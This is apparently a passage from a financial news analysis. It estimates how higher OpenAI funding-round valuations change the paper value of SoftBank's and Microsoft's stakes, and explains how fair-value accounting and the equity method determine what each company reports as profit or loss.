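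SoftBank said in February that it would own about 13% of OpenAI after making all three payments for the March round. Assuming it kept that stake, its holding was worth about $111 billion at March's valuation and about $163 billion at $1.25 trillion. The $30 billion it invested in the March round grew to $44 billion on paper, which accounts for $14 billion of that increase. At $1.4 trillion the holding would have been worth $182 billion, so the lower price reduced SoftBank's potential paper gain by nearly $20 billion.

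SoftBank reports its OpenAI shares at fair value, an estimate of what they would sell for, and counts changes in that estimate as profit or loss. A higher price in a funding round therefore tends to raise its reported profit even though it has sold nothing. The gain can differ from the price increase multiplied by the number of shares SoftBank holds, because accountants also consider the terms of each class of shares. Investors paid on 6 November, after SoftBank's July–September quarter had ended, so a gain based on that sale would normally appear in its October–December accounts.

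Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 reorganization, according to OpenAI's description of its structure. The new shares sold in March would have reduced that to about 23%, not counting any that Microsoft bought. A 23% stake is worth about $288 billion at $1.25 trillion, compared with $196 billion at March's valuation. The first close diluted Microsoft's stake by about 0.2 percentage points.

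Little of that increase would show up in Microsoft's profits. Microsoft has accounted for its stake by the equity method, which means it records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses instead of following the share price. It can also record a gain when OpenAI sells new shares to others at a high enough price, but the gain is small when the sale is less than 1% of the company. OpenAI's losses have a larger effect, since 23% of its $13.5 billion operating loss for the third quarter is about $3.1 billion. The amount Microsoft records depends on OpenAI's net loss, which also includes items such as interest and tax.
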